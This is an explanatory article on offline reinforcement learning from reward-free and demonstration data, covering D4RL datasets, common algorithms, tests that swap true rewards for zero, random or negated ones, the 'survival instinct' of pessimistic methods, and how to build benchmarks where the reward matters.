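# Offline reinforcement learning from diverse data and human demonstrations when no true reward is given

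## The setting: recorded behaviour, no recorded reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number attached to each step of behaviour, and it defines the task. The agent usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) it must learn to act from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour alone. This suits fields where trials are expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where treatment histories already exist and no clinician would let a half-trained program treat patients.

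Records of this kind often include what happened at each step but not how good it was. The problem is then to learn a useful way of acting without that information, and to find out whether the learning worked.

### A ball in a maze

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of simulated tasks with recorded data that became the most widely used benchmark for offline RL. In Maze2D, one of the simplest tasks, an agent moves a ball through a two-dimensional maze by applying a force along each axis. To generate the data, a planner chose a random goal and laid waypoints to it, and a controller steered the ball from one waypoint to the next. Each time the ball reached its goal, the planner chose another, for a total of one to four million steps depending on the size of the maze. At test time, the ball has to reach one fixed place.

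*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) removes the reward from the data. The remaining data is a long record of where a ball went, with no indication of which place matters.

The vocabulary of the field fits this example well. The *state* $s$ is the ball's position and velocity, four numbers in all. The *action* $a$ is the pair of forces. A *transition* is one step of the log, $(s, a, s')$, where $s'$ is the state that followed; an ordinary offline RL dataset has a reward $r$ in each transition too. A run of consecutive transitions is a *trajectory*. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the log, in this case the planner and controller together. (The controller remembers which waypoint it is heading for, and the state leaves that out, so a policy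 that sees only position and velocity cannot always reproduce what the controller did.)

The *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

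The $r$ in this formula is the *true reward*. In Maze2D it depends on how close the ball is to the goal. Another task might be to move the ball counter-clockwise around the maze, or to reach the goal without crossing the middle. The same log could be used for any of these tasks by changing only $r$.

### Why a fixed log is hard to learn from

Suppose for a moment that the log does contain rewards. Many RL methods would use it to estimate a value function $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, the classic method, repeatedly moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

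$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum causes trouble because it ranges over every possible action, including pushes that the controller never made at that spot. A neural network guesses the values of those pushes. Some guesses are too high, and the maximum picks them out. The inflated value then feeds into the target for the state before, so the error spreads backwards. An agent that could act would soon push the ball that way, hit a wall and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't test its guess. Google's *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says more generally that algorithms able in principle to learn from another policy's data usually succeed only when they can also interact with the environment.

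In early experiments, Fu and colleagues ran soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard trial-and-error algorithm, on fixed data from a half-trained one-legged hopping robot. SAC scored 0.8 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while simply copying the recorded actions scored 29.0. But on the smallest maze, SAC scored 88.2 and copying scored 3.8, perhaps because random trips around a small maze leave few pushes untried. On the large maze, SAC scored −1.9.

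When a policy copies logged actions, one mistake can take it to a state unlike any in the log, and it may keep erring from there until the run ends. Levine and colleagues restate a known bound for a learner that sees the *optimal* action for every state in the log. If it errs at rate $\epsilon$ on states like those, the best possible guarantee on its number of mistakes over a run of $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If it could instead visit new states with its own policy and obtain the right actions there, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. They call the underlying problem distributional shift, meaning that a learner trains on one distribution of states and actions and then has to perform on another.

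The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means assigning low value to actions and states that the data do not cover. A method can keep the policy close to the behaviour policy or lower the value estimates of unfamiliar actions. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the pessimistic algorithm CQL scored 58.0 on the hopper data, where SAC had scored 0.8. But CQL scored only 5.7 on the small maze, so pessimism also has drawbacks. Pessimism also makes the learner more likely to repeat the logged behaviour, which on many datasets is enough to do well without an informative reward.

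An offline learner can still produce behaviour that is not in the log. If one recorded trip runs from A to B and another from B to C, it can join them into a route from A to C. Fu and colleagues call this *stitching* and built Maze2D to test it. However, no algorithm can reliably find a high-reward region that is missing from the log.

### The algorithms

Behaviour cloning (BC), the copying method just described, is supervised learning of the recorded actions and uses no reward. Filtered cloning trains only on the best trajectories, often the 10% with the highest return, so it needs a reward to rank them. It appears in papers as BC-10%, BC% or BCP.

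Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, introduced a softer version of that filter, known as AWR. It has two regression steps. The first fits a function $V(s)$ to the returns that followed each state in the data. The second clones the recorded actions, but gives each one the weight

$$w(s,a) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\big(R_{s,a} - V(s)\big)\right)$$

where $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed the action and $\beta > 0$ is a setting called the temperature. The difference $R_{s,a} - V(s)$ is the *advantage*: how much better things went after this action than they usually go from that state. A small $\beta$ makes the policy favour the best actions strongly, and a very large one brings it back to plain cloning. Because exponentials can explode, Peng and colleagues cap the weights.

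They derive the formula by finding the policy that improves on the data's policy $\mu$ as much as possible while staying within a set distance of it. That policy is $\mu(a|s)$ times the weight above, rescaled to sum to one, so an action that $\mu$ never takes keeps probability zero. Shin and colleagues point out that, for data without rewards, treating every reward as zero makes $R_{s,a}$ and $V(s)$ zero and every weight 1, so AWR is exactly behaviour cloning.

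Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps the value function but adds a training penalty that lowers the values of unrecorded actions relative to recorded ones. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. It estimates the value of the better recorded actions in each state, then extracts a policy with the same kind of weighting as AWR. Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC) trains a value function and a policy against each other. The value function must roughly fit the data while minimising the policy's estimated value relative to the behaviour policy's, and the policy is trained to score higher than the behaviour policy even under that value function. Decision Transformer treats a trajectory as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and predicts the next action from the history and the return still to be collected. At test time, the user specifies a high return.

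*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms, including cloning, filtered cloning, CQL, IQL and Decision Transformer, on 114 datasets. No algorithm dominated, and careful tuning often changed the ranking, so none of them is a safe default.

### The data and their names

D4RL's dataset names describe who or what produced the behaviour, and papers often use them without explanation. Besides Maze2D, the main environments are Gym-MuJoCo (simulated running and hopping robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze), Adroit (a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom) and FrankaKitchen (a robot arm in a kitchen).

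| Part of the name | Where it occurs | What the data contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random | Gym-MuJoCo | Behaviour of an untrained policy |
| medium | Gym-MuJoCo | One million steps from a single partly trained policy |
| medium-replay | Gym-MuJoCo | Everything the agent did in training until it reached the medium level |
| medium-expert | Gym-MuJoCo | Expert behaviour and worse behaviour in equal parts |
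| expert | Gym-MuJoCo, Adroit | Behaviour of a fully trained policy |
| human | Adroit | 25 human demonstrations per task |
| cloned | Adroit | Half human demonstrations, half runs of a policy that imitates them |
| umaze, medium, large | Maze2D, AntMaze | The size of the maze |
| play | AntMaze | Trips between hand-picked places |
| diverse | AntMaze | Trips from random starts to random goals |
| complete, partial, mixed | FrankaKitchen | Human demonstrations that cover the required subtasks to differing degrees |

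Some of these names are misleading. "Medium" refers to the level of skill in hopper-medium but to the size of the maze in maze2d-medium. In robotics, "play" data usually come from a person operating a robot with no set task, but D4RL's play data come from a planner. The kitchen data come from humans, though you can't tell from the name. Human datasets tend to be smaller (pen-human has 5,000 transitions, pen-expert 500,000), and human behaviour is less consistent than a program's.

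The broader term *diverse dataset* covers any data from several policies, tasks or skill levels, where a policy can stay close to the data and still behave in more than one way. Maze2D and medium-replay are both examples.

D4RL remains the default benchmark, but it depends on unmaintained software. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) regenerates many of its datasets on current software, under names such as D4RL/door/human-v2. The new data are close to the old but not identical. The maze ball task differs most. Its new version, Point Maze, gives the policy its goal and measures scores against different reference returns, so its results are not comparable with published Maze2D results. For the kitchen datasets, Fu and colleagues write that part of the "partial" data solves the whole task and that no trajectory in "mixed" does, but Younis and colleagues say the reverse. Anyone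 whose argument depends on the difference would need to check the trajectories.

### From supervision to a policy

The learner needs some information about what the task is. This can come from a few demonstrations, such as five trips to the desired goal. A person can also add reward labels to a small part of the log by scoring some states or marking some trips as successes. *Preference labels* require less of the person, who watches two short trajectory segments and says which is better. A more recent option is to replace the human judge with a pretrained model. For example, a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, can compare a picture of the maze with the sentence "the ball is in the top left corner".

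Many preference experiments replace the person with a *scripted teacher*, a program that selects the segment with the higher return under the true reward. This makes large comparisons practical, but the labels are unusually reliable because they always match the true reward.

Whatever the source, most work follows the same procedure:

1. Recover a reward: fit a function $\hat r(s,a)$ to the supervision.
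2. Label the data: compute $\hat r$ for every transition in the log, so that $(s,a,s')$ becomes $(s,a,\hat r,s')$.
3. Run an offline RL algorithm on the labelled data as if $\hat r$ were the true reward.

This approach is appealing because the third step can use any existing algorithm unchanged. The risk is that a small amount of supervision determines the rewards for a much larger dataset. In one of Shin and colleagues' maze experiments, fifteen comparisons were used to label a million transitions. Any errors in $\hat r$ become part of what the policy is trained to maximise.

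Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also describe this pipeline as the usual one for preferences, but object that reward models overfit when labels are scarce. Their alternative first learns a family of policies from the unlabelled log, indexed by a vector and meant to cover many possible rewards. It then uses the preferences, without a separate reward model, to search for the right vector and adjust the representation.

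### The oracle agent and the normalised score

When a policy trained this way does badly, the recovered reward may be wrong, or the data and the algorithm may be too weak for the task. An *oracle agent*, trained on the same data with the same algorithm but with the true reward, helps to distinguish these causes. If it fails too, a better recovered reward may not help much. This comparison requires a task with a known true reward, which is why this research relies heavily on benchmarks where the reward is hidden from the method being tested.

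Returns differ enormously in scale between tasks, so papers report a *normalised score*. Fu and colleagues define it as

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R$ is the average return of the policy under test. On HalfCheetah, for instance, a random policy gets about −286 by Shin and colleagues' measurement and the reference expert gets 12,135. Cloning the medium data earned Fu and colleagues a return of 4,196, which is a score of 36.1. Scores can exceed 100 or fall below 0.

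The meaning of a normalized score of 100 varies. In D4RL, it corresponds to the performance of a SAC agent on Gym-MuJoCo, the performance of the data-collecting controller on Maze2D, and an estimate of the maximum possible score on AntMaze and FrankaKitchen. Omi and colleagues use a scale with an upper reference of 1, set to the dataset's average return, so a score of 1 means doing as well as the data.

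When Shin and colleagues test recovered rewards, they scale scores so that the oracle agent gets 100. This can make a weak result look better than it is. On halfcheetah-expert, their oracle agent, AWR with the true reward, reached a return of only 468, which is 100 on their scale but about 6 on D4RL's.

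## Testing whether a dataset needs a reward at all

It makes sense to check whether a dataset needs a reward before recovering one. This can be done by replacing the recorded rewards with useless ones, retraining, and measuring how far performance drops. If an algorithm does the task just as well when every reward is zero, a good score with a recovered reward is no evidence that the recovered reward is right.

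### The procedure

The test requires a task whose true reward the tester knows.

1. Train an algorithm on the dataset with the true reward. This gives the oracle agent.
2. Make copies of the dataset and overwrite every reward: with zero in one copy, with the dataset's average reward in another, with random numbers in a third, and with the negated true reward in a fourth.
3. Train the same algorithm on each copy, with the same number of random seeds and the same treatment of episode endings.
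4. Score every policy by the true reward. Score a cloned policy and a random policy too.
5. Compare the oracle agent with the agents from step 3.

Zeros, averages and random numbers are trivial rewards because they carry no information about the task. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average a half, so on a large dataset they act much like a noisy constant. The negated reward is a harsher test because it carries a lot of information about the task but favours worse behaviour over better. An algorithm that simply maximised it should do very badly.

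The idea is older than offline preference learning. Shin and colleagues credit Freire and others with observing in 2020 that a learned reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough to imitate an RL policy.

### Results on D4RL

Shin and colleagues ran the zero and average versions of the test on 17 D4RL datasets. Their main results use AWR and average over three seeds. These are the returns for 13 of the datasets, with the column headed RANDOM as they print it:

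| Dataset | Degradation | True reward | Zero | Average | RANDOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| maze2d-umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| flow-merge-random | 57.7% | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 |
| kitchen-complete | 25.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0% | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 |
| kitchen-mixed | 16.7% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
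| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4.6% | 4138.2 | 3830.2 | 3934.7 | −285.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 2.5% | 4096.0 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | −285.8 |
| flow-ring-random | 0.3% | −42.5 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −166.2 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 0.0% | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 |
| hopper-medium | 0.0% | 1152.1 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 18.3 |
| hopper-expert | 0.0% | 571.7 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 18.3 |
| kitchen-partial | 0.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

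(The flow tasks are traffic simulations. In flow-merge the agent directs traffic at a highway merge.)

The degradation percentage is their summary measure:

$$100 \times \frac{\max\big(G - \max(A, Z, P),\ 0\big)}{G - \min(A, Z, P)}$$

$G$ is the return with the true reward, $A$ with the average reward, $Z$ with zero reward, and $P$ is the RANDOM figure. For flow-merge-random, the best of the three alternatives is 117.0 and the worst is 85.2, so the degradation is (160.3 − 117.0) / (160.3 − 85.2) = 43.3 / 75.1 = 57.7%. On hopper-medium, the constant reward does better than the true one, which would make the numerator negative, so the formula sets it to zero. The constant's 41-point lead could easily be noise with only three seeds, but the results show no loss that a recovered reward could repair.

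Ten of the 17 datasets have a degradation below 5%. If the rewards in one of these datasets are hidden and then recovered, a score close to the oracle agent's is very weak evidence that the recovery method works.

### Reading the percentage carefully

The RANDOM column sits beside columns for average and zero rewards, but it almost certainly reports the return of a policy that acts at random, so these tables contain no test of training on random rewards. The figure is −285.8 for all five HalfCheetah datasets and 18.3 for all five Hopper datasets, and the same numbers appear in the separate tables for three other algorithms. Training on different data with different algorithms would not give returns that match to the decimal place, whereas the return of a random policy depends only on the environment.

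On flow-merge-random, the degradation is only 57.7% because the random policy scored 117.0, higher than AWR with either trivial reward. The true reward improved AWR's return by about 75 points, but only 43.3 of them count toward the numerator. The same thing happened on maze2d-medium, and both datasets clearly need a reward.

Shin and colleagues used a 20% threshold to choose datasets for their reward-learning experiments. Five datasets qualified: flow-merge-random, the two mazes, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete, though the last two are doubtful. Because so few existing tasks were suitable, they also designed new ones.

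On halfcheetah-random the unrounded figure is 19.98%, just under the threshold. A bigger problem is that the oracle agent's return of 11.0 is only about 2.4 on D4RL's 100-point scale. Training with the true reward instead of the better trivial one adds only half a point on that scale, so a recovered reward has almost no room to improve on the trivial one.

For kitchen-complete, the printed returns are 0.3 with the true reward and 0.3 with zeros, which would make the degradation 0% rather than the reported 25%. Rounding hides the difference, since returns of 0.34 and 0.255, for example, both print as 0.3 and give exactly 25%. Kitchen-partial has the same four printed returns and a reported degradation of 0%. The 16.7% reported for kitchen-mixed is harder to explain. Its average-reward agent beat the true-reward agent by 0.5 to 0.3, so the formula gives 0%, and rounding can't account for the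 difference.

The choice of denominator also has a large effect. An earlier workshop version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), has the same returns but divides by the absolute value of $G$ and sets the threshold at 25%. Flow-merge-random is then 27.0% instead of 57.7%. Halfcheetah-random is 539.1% instead of 20.0%, because its denominator is only 11.0.

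A degradation near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that trivial rewards are good enough or that the oracle agent failed. Shin and colleagues conclude that expert data need no reward, but on halfcheetah-expert their AWR agents fell far short of expert performance whichever reward they were trained with. Their runs with BEAR, an algorithm that keeps the policy within the range of the recorded actions, support the conclusion better. On the same data, BEAR scored 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with all rewards set to zero.

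Whether a dataset needs a reward also depends on the algorithm. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR degrades by 4.6% without the true reward, while CQL degrades by 73% by the same formula. CQL scores 5,603 with the true reward, 1,145 with the average reward and −512 with zero rewards.

### Why AWR can do without a reward

With every reward at zero, all of AWR's weights are 1 and it becomes behaviour cloning. The zero column in the table therefore shows how well cloning does, and for AWR the test is whether favouring the better actions improves on copying all of them. In hopper-medium, one policy produced all the data, so there are few better actions to favour. In Maze2D, copying produces trips to random places, but the agent has to reach one particular place.

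A constant reward would also cancel out if every trajectory from a given state had the same length. When some end early, the return depends on trajectory length. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, a run that lasts 50 more steps has a return of 39.5, and one that lasts 500 more has a return of 99.3. If both kinds are equally common from some state, $V(s)$ is 69.4 and the advantages are −29.9 and +29.9. At a temperature of 30, the weights are 0.37 and 2.7, so actions from the long run count about seven times as much. With a negative constant, AWR favours the short runs instead.

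In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a positive constant rewards staying upright. The true reward also gives one point per step for being upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Using the average reward at every step did better than using zeros on all five Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps and its length therefore reveals nothing about the reward, the average did better on three of five datasets.

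### Wrong rewards that beat the true one

Reduction to cloning explains how an agent trained on zero rewards can match a cloned policy, but not how it could do much better. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports many cases in which such an agent did much better.

They trained about 16,000 agents with zeros, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the negated true reward. The algorithms were ATAC, IQL, CQL, Decision Transformer and PSPI, a pessimistic method related to ATAC. The data were 15 D4RL datasets from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 15 tasks from Meta-World, a suite in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and so on. Final results average over ten seeds with 50 test episodes each. The D4RL scores for ATAC include these:

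| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
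| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards beat the true reward, and they beat cloning by nearly 40 points. The agents also stayed upright, even though a zero reward gives no incentive to do so and the negated reward penalises it. The recorded runs last 457 steps on average, while ATAC's agent trained on zero rewards lasted nearly the full 1,000.

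### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues explain this with a theorem about pessimism and the data together. The argument goes in four steps.

The starting point is a cost $c_\mu(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the pair $(s,a)$ lies outside the data distribution $\mu$ and 0 otherwise. A policy that always stays within the data distribution has a total cost of zero.

Next comes a condition on the algorithm. A dataset leaves open what the rewards are outside it, and a pessimistic algorithm prepares for the worst. Formally, the learned policy must do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, under *every* reward function that matches the recorded rewards $\tilde r$ inside the data and takes any value down to some large negative number outside. One such function is $\tilde r - \lambda c_\mu$, which charges a fine of $\lambda$ for each step outside the data. A policy can only do well under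 a heavy fine if it hardly ever leaves. The algorithm therefore approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le 0$$

where $V^\pi_f(d_0)$ is the expected discounted sum of $f$ from the starting states. Nobody wrote this constraint into the algorithm, and it holds whether or not $\tilde r$ is right. The authors call the resulting tendency the *survival instinct*.

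The third step concerns the data. A dataset is $1/\epsilon$-*positively biased* for a class of wrong rewards if, whichever of them is used for $\tilde r$, any policy that nearly solves this constrained problem also comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible true return. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the bias is infinite, and every such policy achieves the best possible true return despite the wrong reward.

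Together, these imply that an agent trained on a wrong reward falls short of the best true return by at most $\epsilon$ plus an error that shrinks with more pessimism and more data. Offline RL can thus succeed with either a correct reward or positively biased data.

The argument depends heavily on its third step. Positive data bias is more or less defined as the property that makes wrong rewards harmless, so the theorem is informative only where someone can establish the bias separately. Li and colleagues prove it for a few cases. Data from an optimal policy have infinite positive bias, because a policy can stay within the data only by acting optimally. This no longer holds if the data come from an expert who occasionally takes a terrible action. Cloning can handle such data because it copies rare actions rarely, but the constraint allows any action that occurs in the data, including the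 terrible one.

The theorem also assumes that the data cover what an optimal policy would do, and it does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data's coverage. The proofs apply to ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not to IQL, CQL or Decision Transformer.

Li and colleagues tested the constraint more directly in a separate experiment. They took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost, and ran ATAC on the rest with no other safety measure. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 datasets, compared with 7 for the best specialised algorithm for each dataset, which was trained on the full data with the costs visible. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC incurred about three to six times the allowed cost, so deleting the unsafe data does not guarantee safe behaviour.

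### Length bias

The main source of positive bias in non-expert data is *length bias*, where longer trajectories are also better. For example, in a small grid world from the same paper, the true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava, and the recorded runs are mediocre. A run ends early if the agent touches lava. Otherwise it continues until time is up, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there.

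Li and colleagues trained a pessimistic tabular method on these runs. It starts from the lowest possible values and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the data. A run that stops early leads into a region with no data, where values stay at their lowest. The runs that continue longest end at the key. The method learned the same policy, which goes to the key, whether the rewards were zeros, random numbers or the negated reward. The cloned policy failed because it copied the bad runs along with the good ones.

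Hopper has the same structure. The run ends when the robot falls, so few or no steps follow the states just before a fall. Pessimism gives these states low values, which spread backwards to the actions that caused the fall. Cloning copies actions without considering their later consequences, so the robot can still fall even if each action is in the data. In hopper-medium, return is almost proportional to episode length, because all the data comes from a single half-trained policy that hops forwards for as long as it stays up. An agent that learns to avoid falling from these runs therefore also learns to hop.

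For Meta-World, Li and colleagues generated 110 runs per task, 10 from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added. They also had to change the environment so that a run ends with a terminal flag when the robot succeeds, and failures continue to a time limit of 500 steps. The flag makes a success look like a state that lasts for ever, while a time-out looks like the point where the data stops. On the peg insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 83% to 92% of the time with wrong rewards. Behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time. Random and negated rewards are never below zero in this set-up, so the long failures collect more reward than the short successes, and ATAC's pessimism had to outweigh that difference.

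In the original environment every run lasts 500 steps, and the authors say that such data generally have no positive bias. These agents learned without a useful reward, but their data was labelled with a flag that marks success, which is information about the task.

### Where wrong rewards fail

The replay datasets mix many levels of skill, so they offer many ways to stay inside the data. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with the true reward to between 48.1 and 77.2 with wrong rewards, and PSPI's fell from 101.4 to between 31.0 and 46.9. PSPI's agent trained on the negated reward stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every seed but failed at the task, scoring only 31.0. It had probably learned to stand still, which keeps it inside the data and avoids the penalty for moving forwards.

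Wider coverage in a dataset raises the best result that an algorithm can reach with the true reward, but it also gives the algorithm more ways to go wrong when the reward is poor. Li and colleagues conclude that, without a good reward, a diverse dataset can even hurt, despite the common recommendation to collect data that are as varied as possible.

HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so there is no length bias to exploit. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC with wrong rewards does about as well as cloning. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, where good and mediocre runs are equally safe, it does worse than cloning, scoring between 41.0 and 46.4 with wrong rewards, compared with 67.9 for cloning and 91.5 for ATAC with the true reward. ATAC does well with wrong rewards only on halfcheetah-expert, because of the bias in expert data.

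The halfcheetah-random results again depend on the algorithm. CQL scores 30.7 with the true reward and at most 1.0 with the others, so the reward matters on this dataset. ATAC scores 2.2 with every reward, including the true one, because it is too conservative to use the reward information. Testing with ATAC alone could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the reward is irrelevant.

Wrong rewards also hurt performance on some Meta-World tasks. On the drawer-opening task, ATAC's success rate dropped from 72% to 35% when zeros replaced the true reward, while behaviour cloning reached 88%. CQL opened the door in 82% of trials with the true reward and in at most 12% with a wrong one. Decision Transformer's scores hardly change with the reward on most datasets. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it does not explicitly maximise return, so its stable scores are weak evidence for a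 survival instinct.

### The missing falls

CQL on Walker2d appears to be the clearest failure. Its scores with wrong rewards are close to zero on most of the datasets, except walker2d-expert, where it scores 108 with every reward. But the reward was not the only difference between runs, because Li and colleagues also removed the terminal transitions, the steps on which the robot falls, from the Hopper and Walker2d data whenever they used a wrong reward.

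They had reasons. A terminal flag tells the algorithm that the run has reached a permanent state. If that state is lying on the floor, then falling counts as staying inside the data, and the survival instinct offers no protection. D4RL also stores a placeholder instead of a real next state on these transitions. Still, the comparison with the ordinary true-reward agent now mixes two changes. To separate them, the authors also trained agents on the true reward with the falls removed:

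| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, CQL | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert, CQL | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| walker2d-medium-expert, IQL | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay, ATAC | 85.7 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
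| hopper-medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

With the falls removed, CQL collapses on these datasets even with the true reward, so its failure there isn't evidence that it needs a correct reward. Li and colleagues suspect that its value estimates become unstable without terminal signals. Stranger still, IQL on walker2d-medium-expert does far better with zero rewards than with the true reward once the falls are removed. Removing the falls changes ATAC's results little, so its losses on the replay data do come from the reward. For these two robots, a fair test uses the column with the falls removed.

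### Estimating the bias

Li and colleagues also propose a number for the positive bias of a dataset:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\ 0\}}$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the true returns of agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the ratio is 100/20 = 5. If the worst gets 20, it is 100/80 = 1.25. If the worst matches the best return, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, as happened with ATAC on hopper-expert and walker2d-expert.

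If 100 is taken as the best score, ATAC's results give an estimate of about 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay. PSPI's results give 1.4 for hopper-medium-replay, so this estimate too depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. The scale is very uneven. Raising the worst score from 20 to 80 moves the estimate from 1.25 to 5, while raising it from 90 to 99 moves the estimate from 10 to 100. The estimate also depends on where zero is set on the scale of returns.

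The bias estimate uses the worst of the wrong rewards, whereas the degradation percentage uses the best alternative, so the two can disagree. On hopper-medium, CQL scored 85.0 with the true reward, 89.0 with the negated reward and 36.9 with random rewards. The degradation percentage shows no loss because the negated reward did better than the true one, but the bias estimate is only 1.6 because random rewards lowered the score so much. The best trivial score is the more useful one for choosing a benchmark for recovered rewards, since a recovered reward has to beat it, while the worst is more useful for deciding whether to train without a reward.

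Neither number is available without the true reward, and even the agents trained on zeros had some indirect help from it. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four pessimism settings for each dataset and reward, and kept the one with the best *true* score before running the final seeds. The best setting varies a great deal: for ATAC on hopper-medium, it was 100 with zeros and 1 with the negated reward. Someone with unlabelled data couldn't choose the setting in the same way.

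## Building a benchmark in which the reward matters

Comparing ways of recovering a reward requires data on which an agent does the task well when trained with the true reward and badly when trained with a trivial one. Few of the D4RL datasets that Shin and colleagues tested meet that condition.

### Choosing the behaviour and the tasks

Shin and colleagues found that the reward matters most in highly varied data, such as random behaviour, and in data from many tasks, where staying close to the logged behaviour is not enough. But random behaviour may never reach the states that matter, and then even the oracle agent does badly, as AWR did on halfcheetah-random. Multi-task data usually contain some competent behaviour for the oracle agent to learn from.

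It also helps to define several tasks on the same log. Suppose the true reward is for making a simulated robot run forwards in one task and backwards in another. If every reward is set to zero, the training data for the two tasks are identical, so the agent learns the same policy for both, apart from random variation between seeds. That policy can't run in both directions, so training with a trivial reward can succeed on at most one task.

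A benchmark should use the true reward only to score policies and, where a scripted teacher replaces a person, to produce labels. The reward can still influence the data indirectly, for example when a replay dataset comes from an agent that trained on it. Such an agent tends to spend more and more time in high-reward states, so the states that occur often in the dataset tend to be good ones. A learner can benefit from this without seeing any reward.

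### How a recording can reveal the task

The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, warns about episodes of variable length. Someone has to design the condition that ends an episode, and that condition usually reflects the task. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, the episode ends when the car reaches the top. A reward of +1 at every step is enough to solve CartPole, and −1 at every step is enough for MountainCar. A reward learner therefore only has to get the sign of the reward right in these tasks.

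Some algorithms favour one reward sign before any training. The imitation developers cite an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL reached a third of expert performance without any expert demonstrations. GAIL trains a policy to fool a classifier that tries to distinguish it from an expert.

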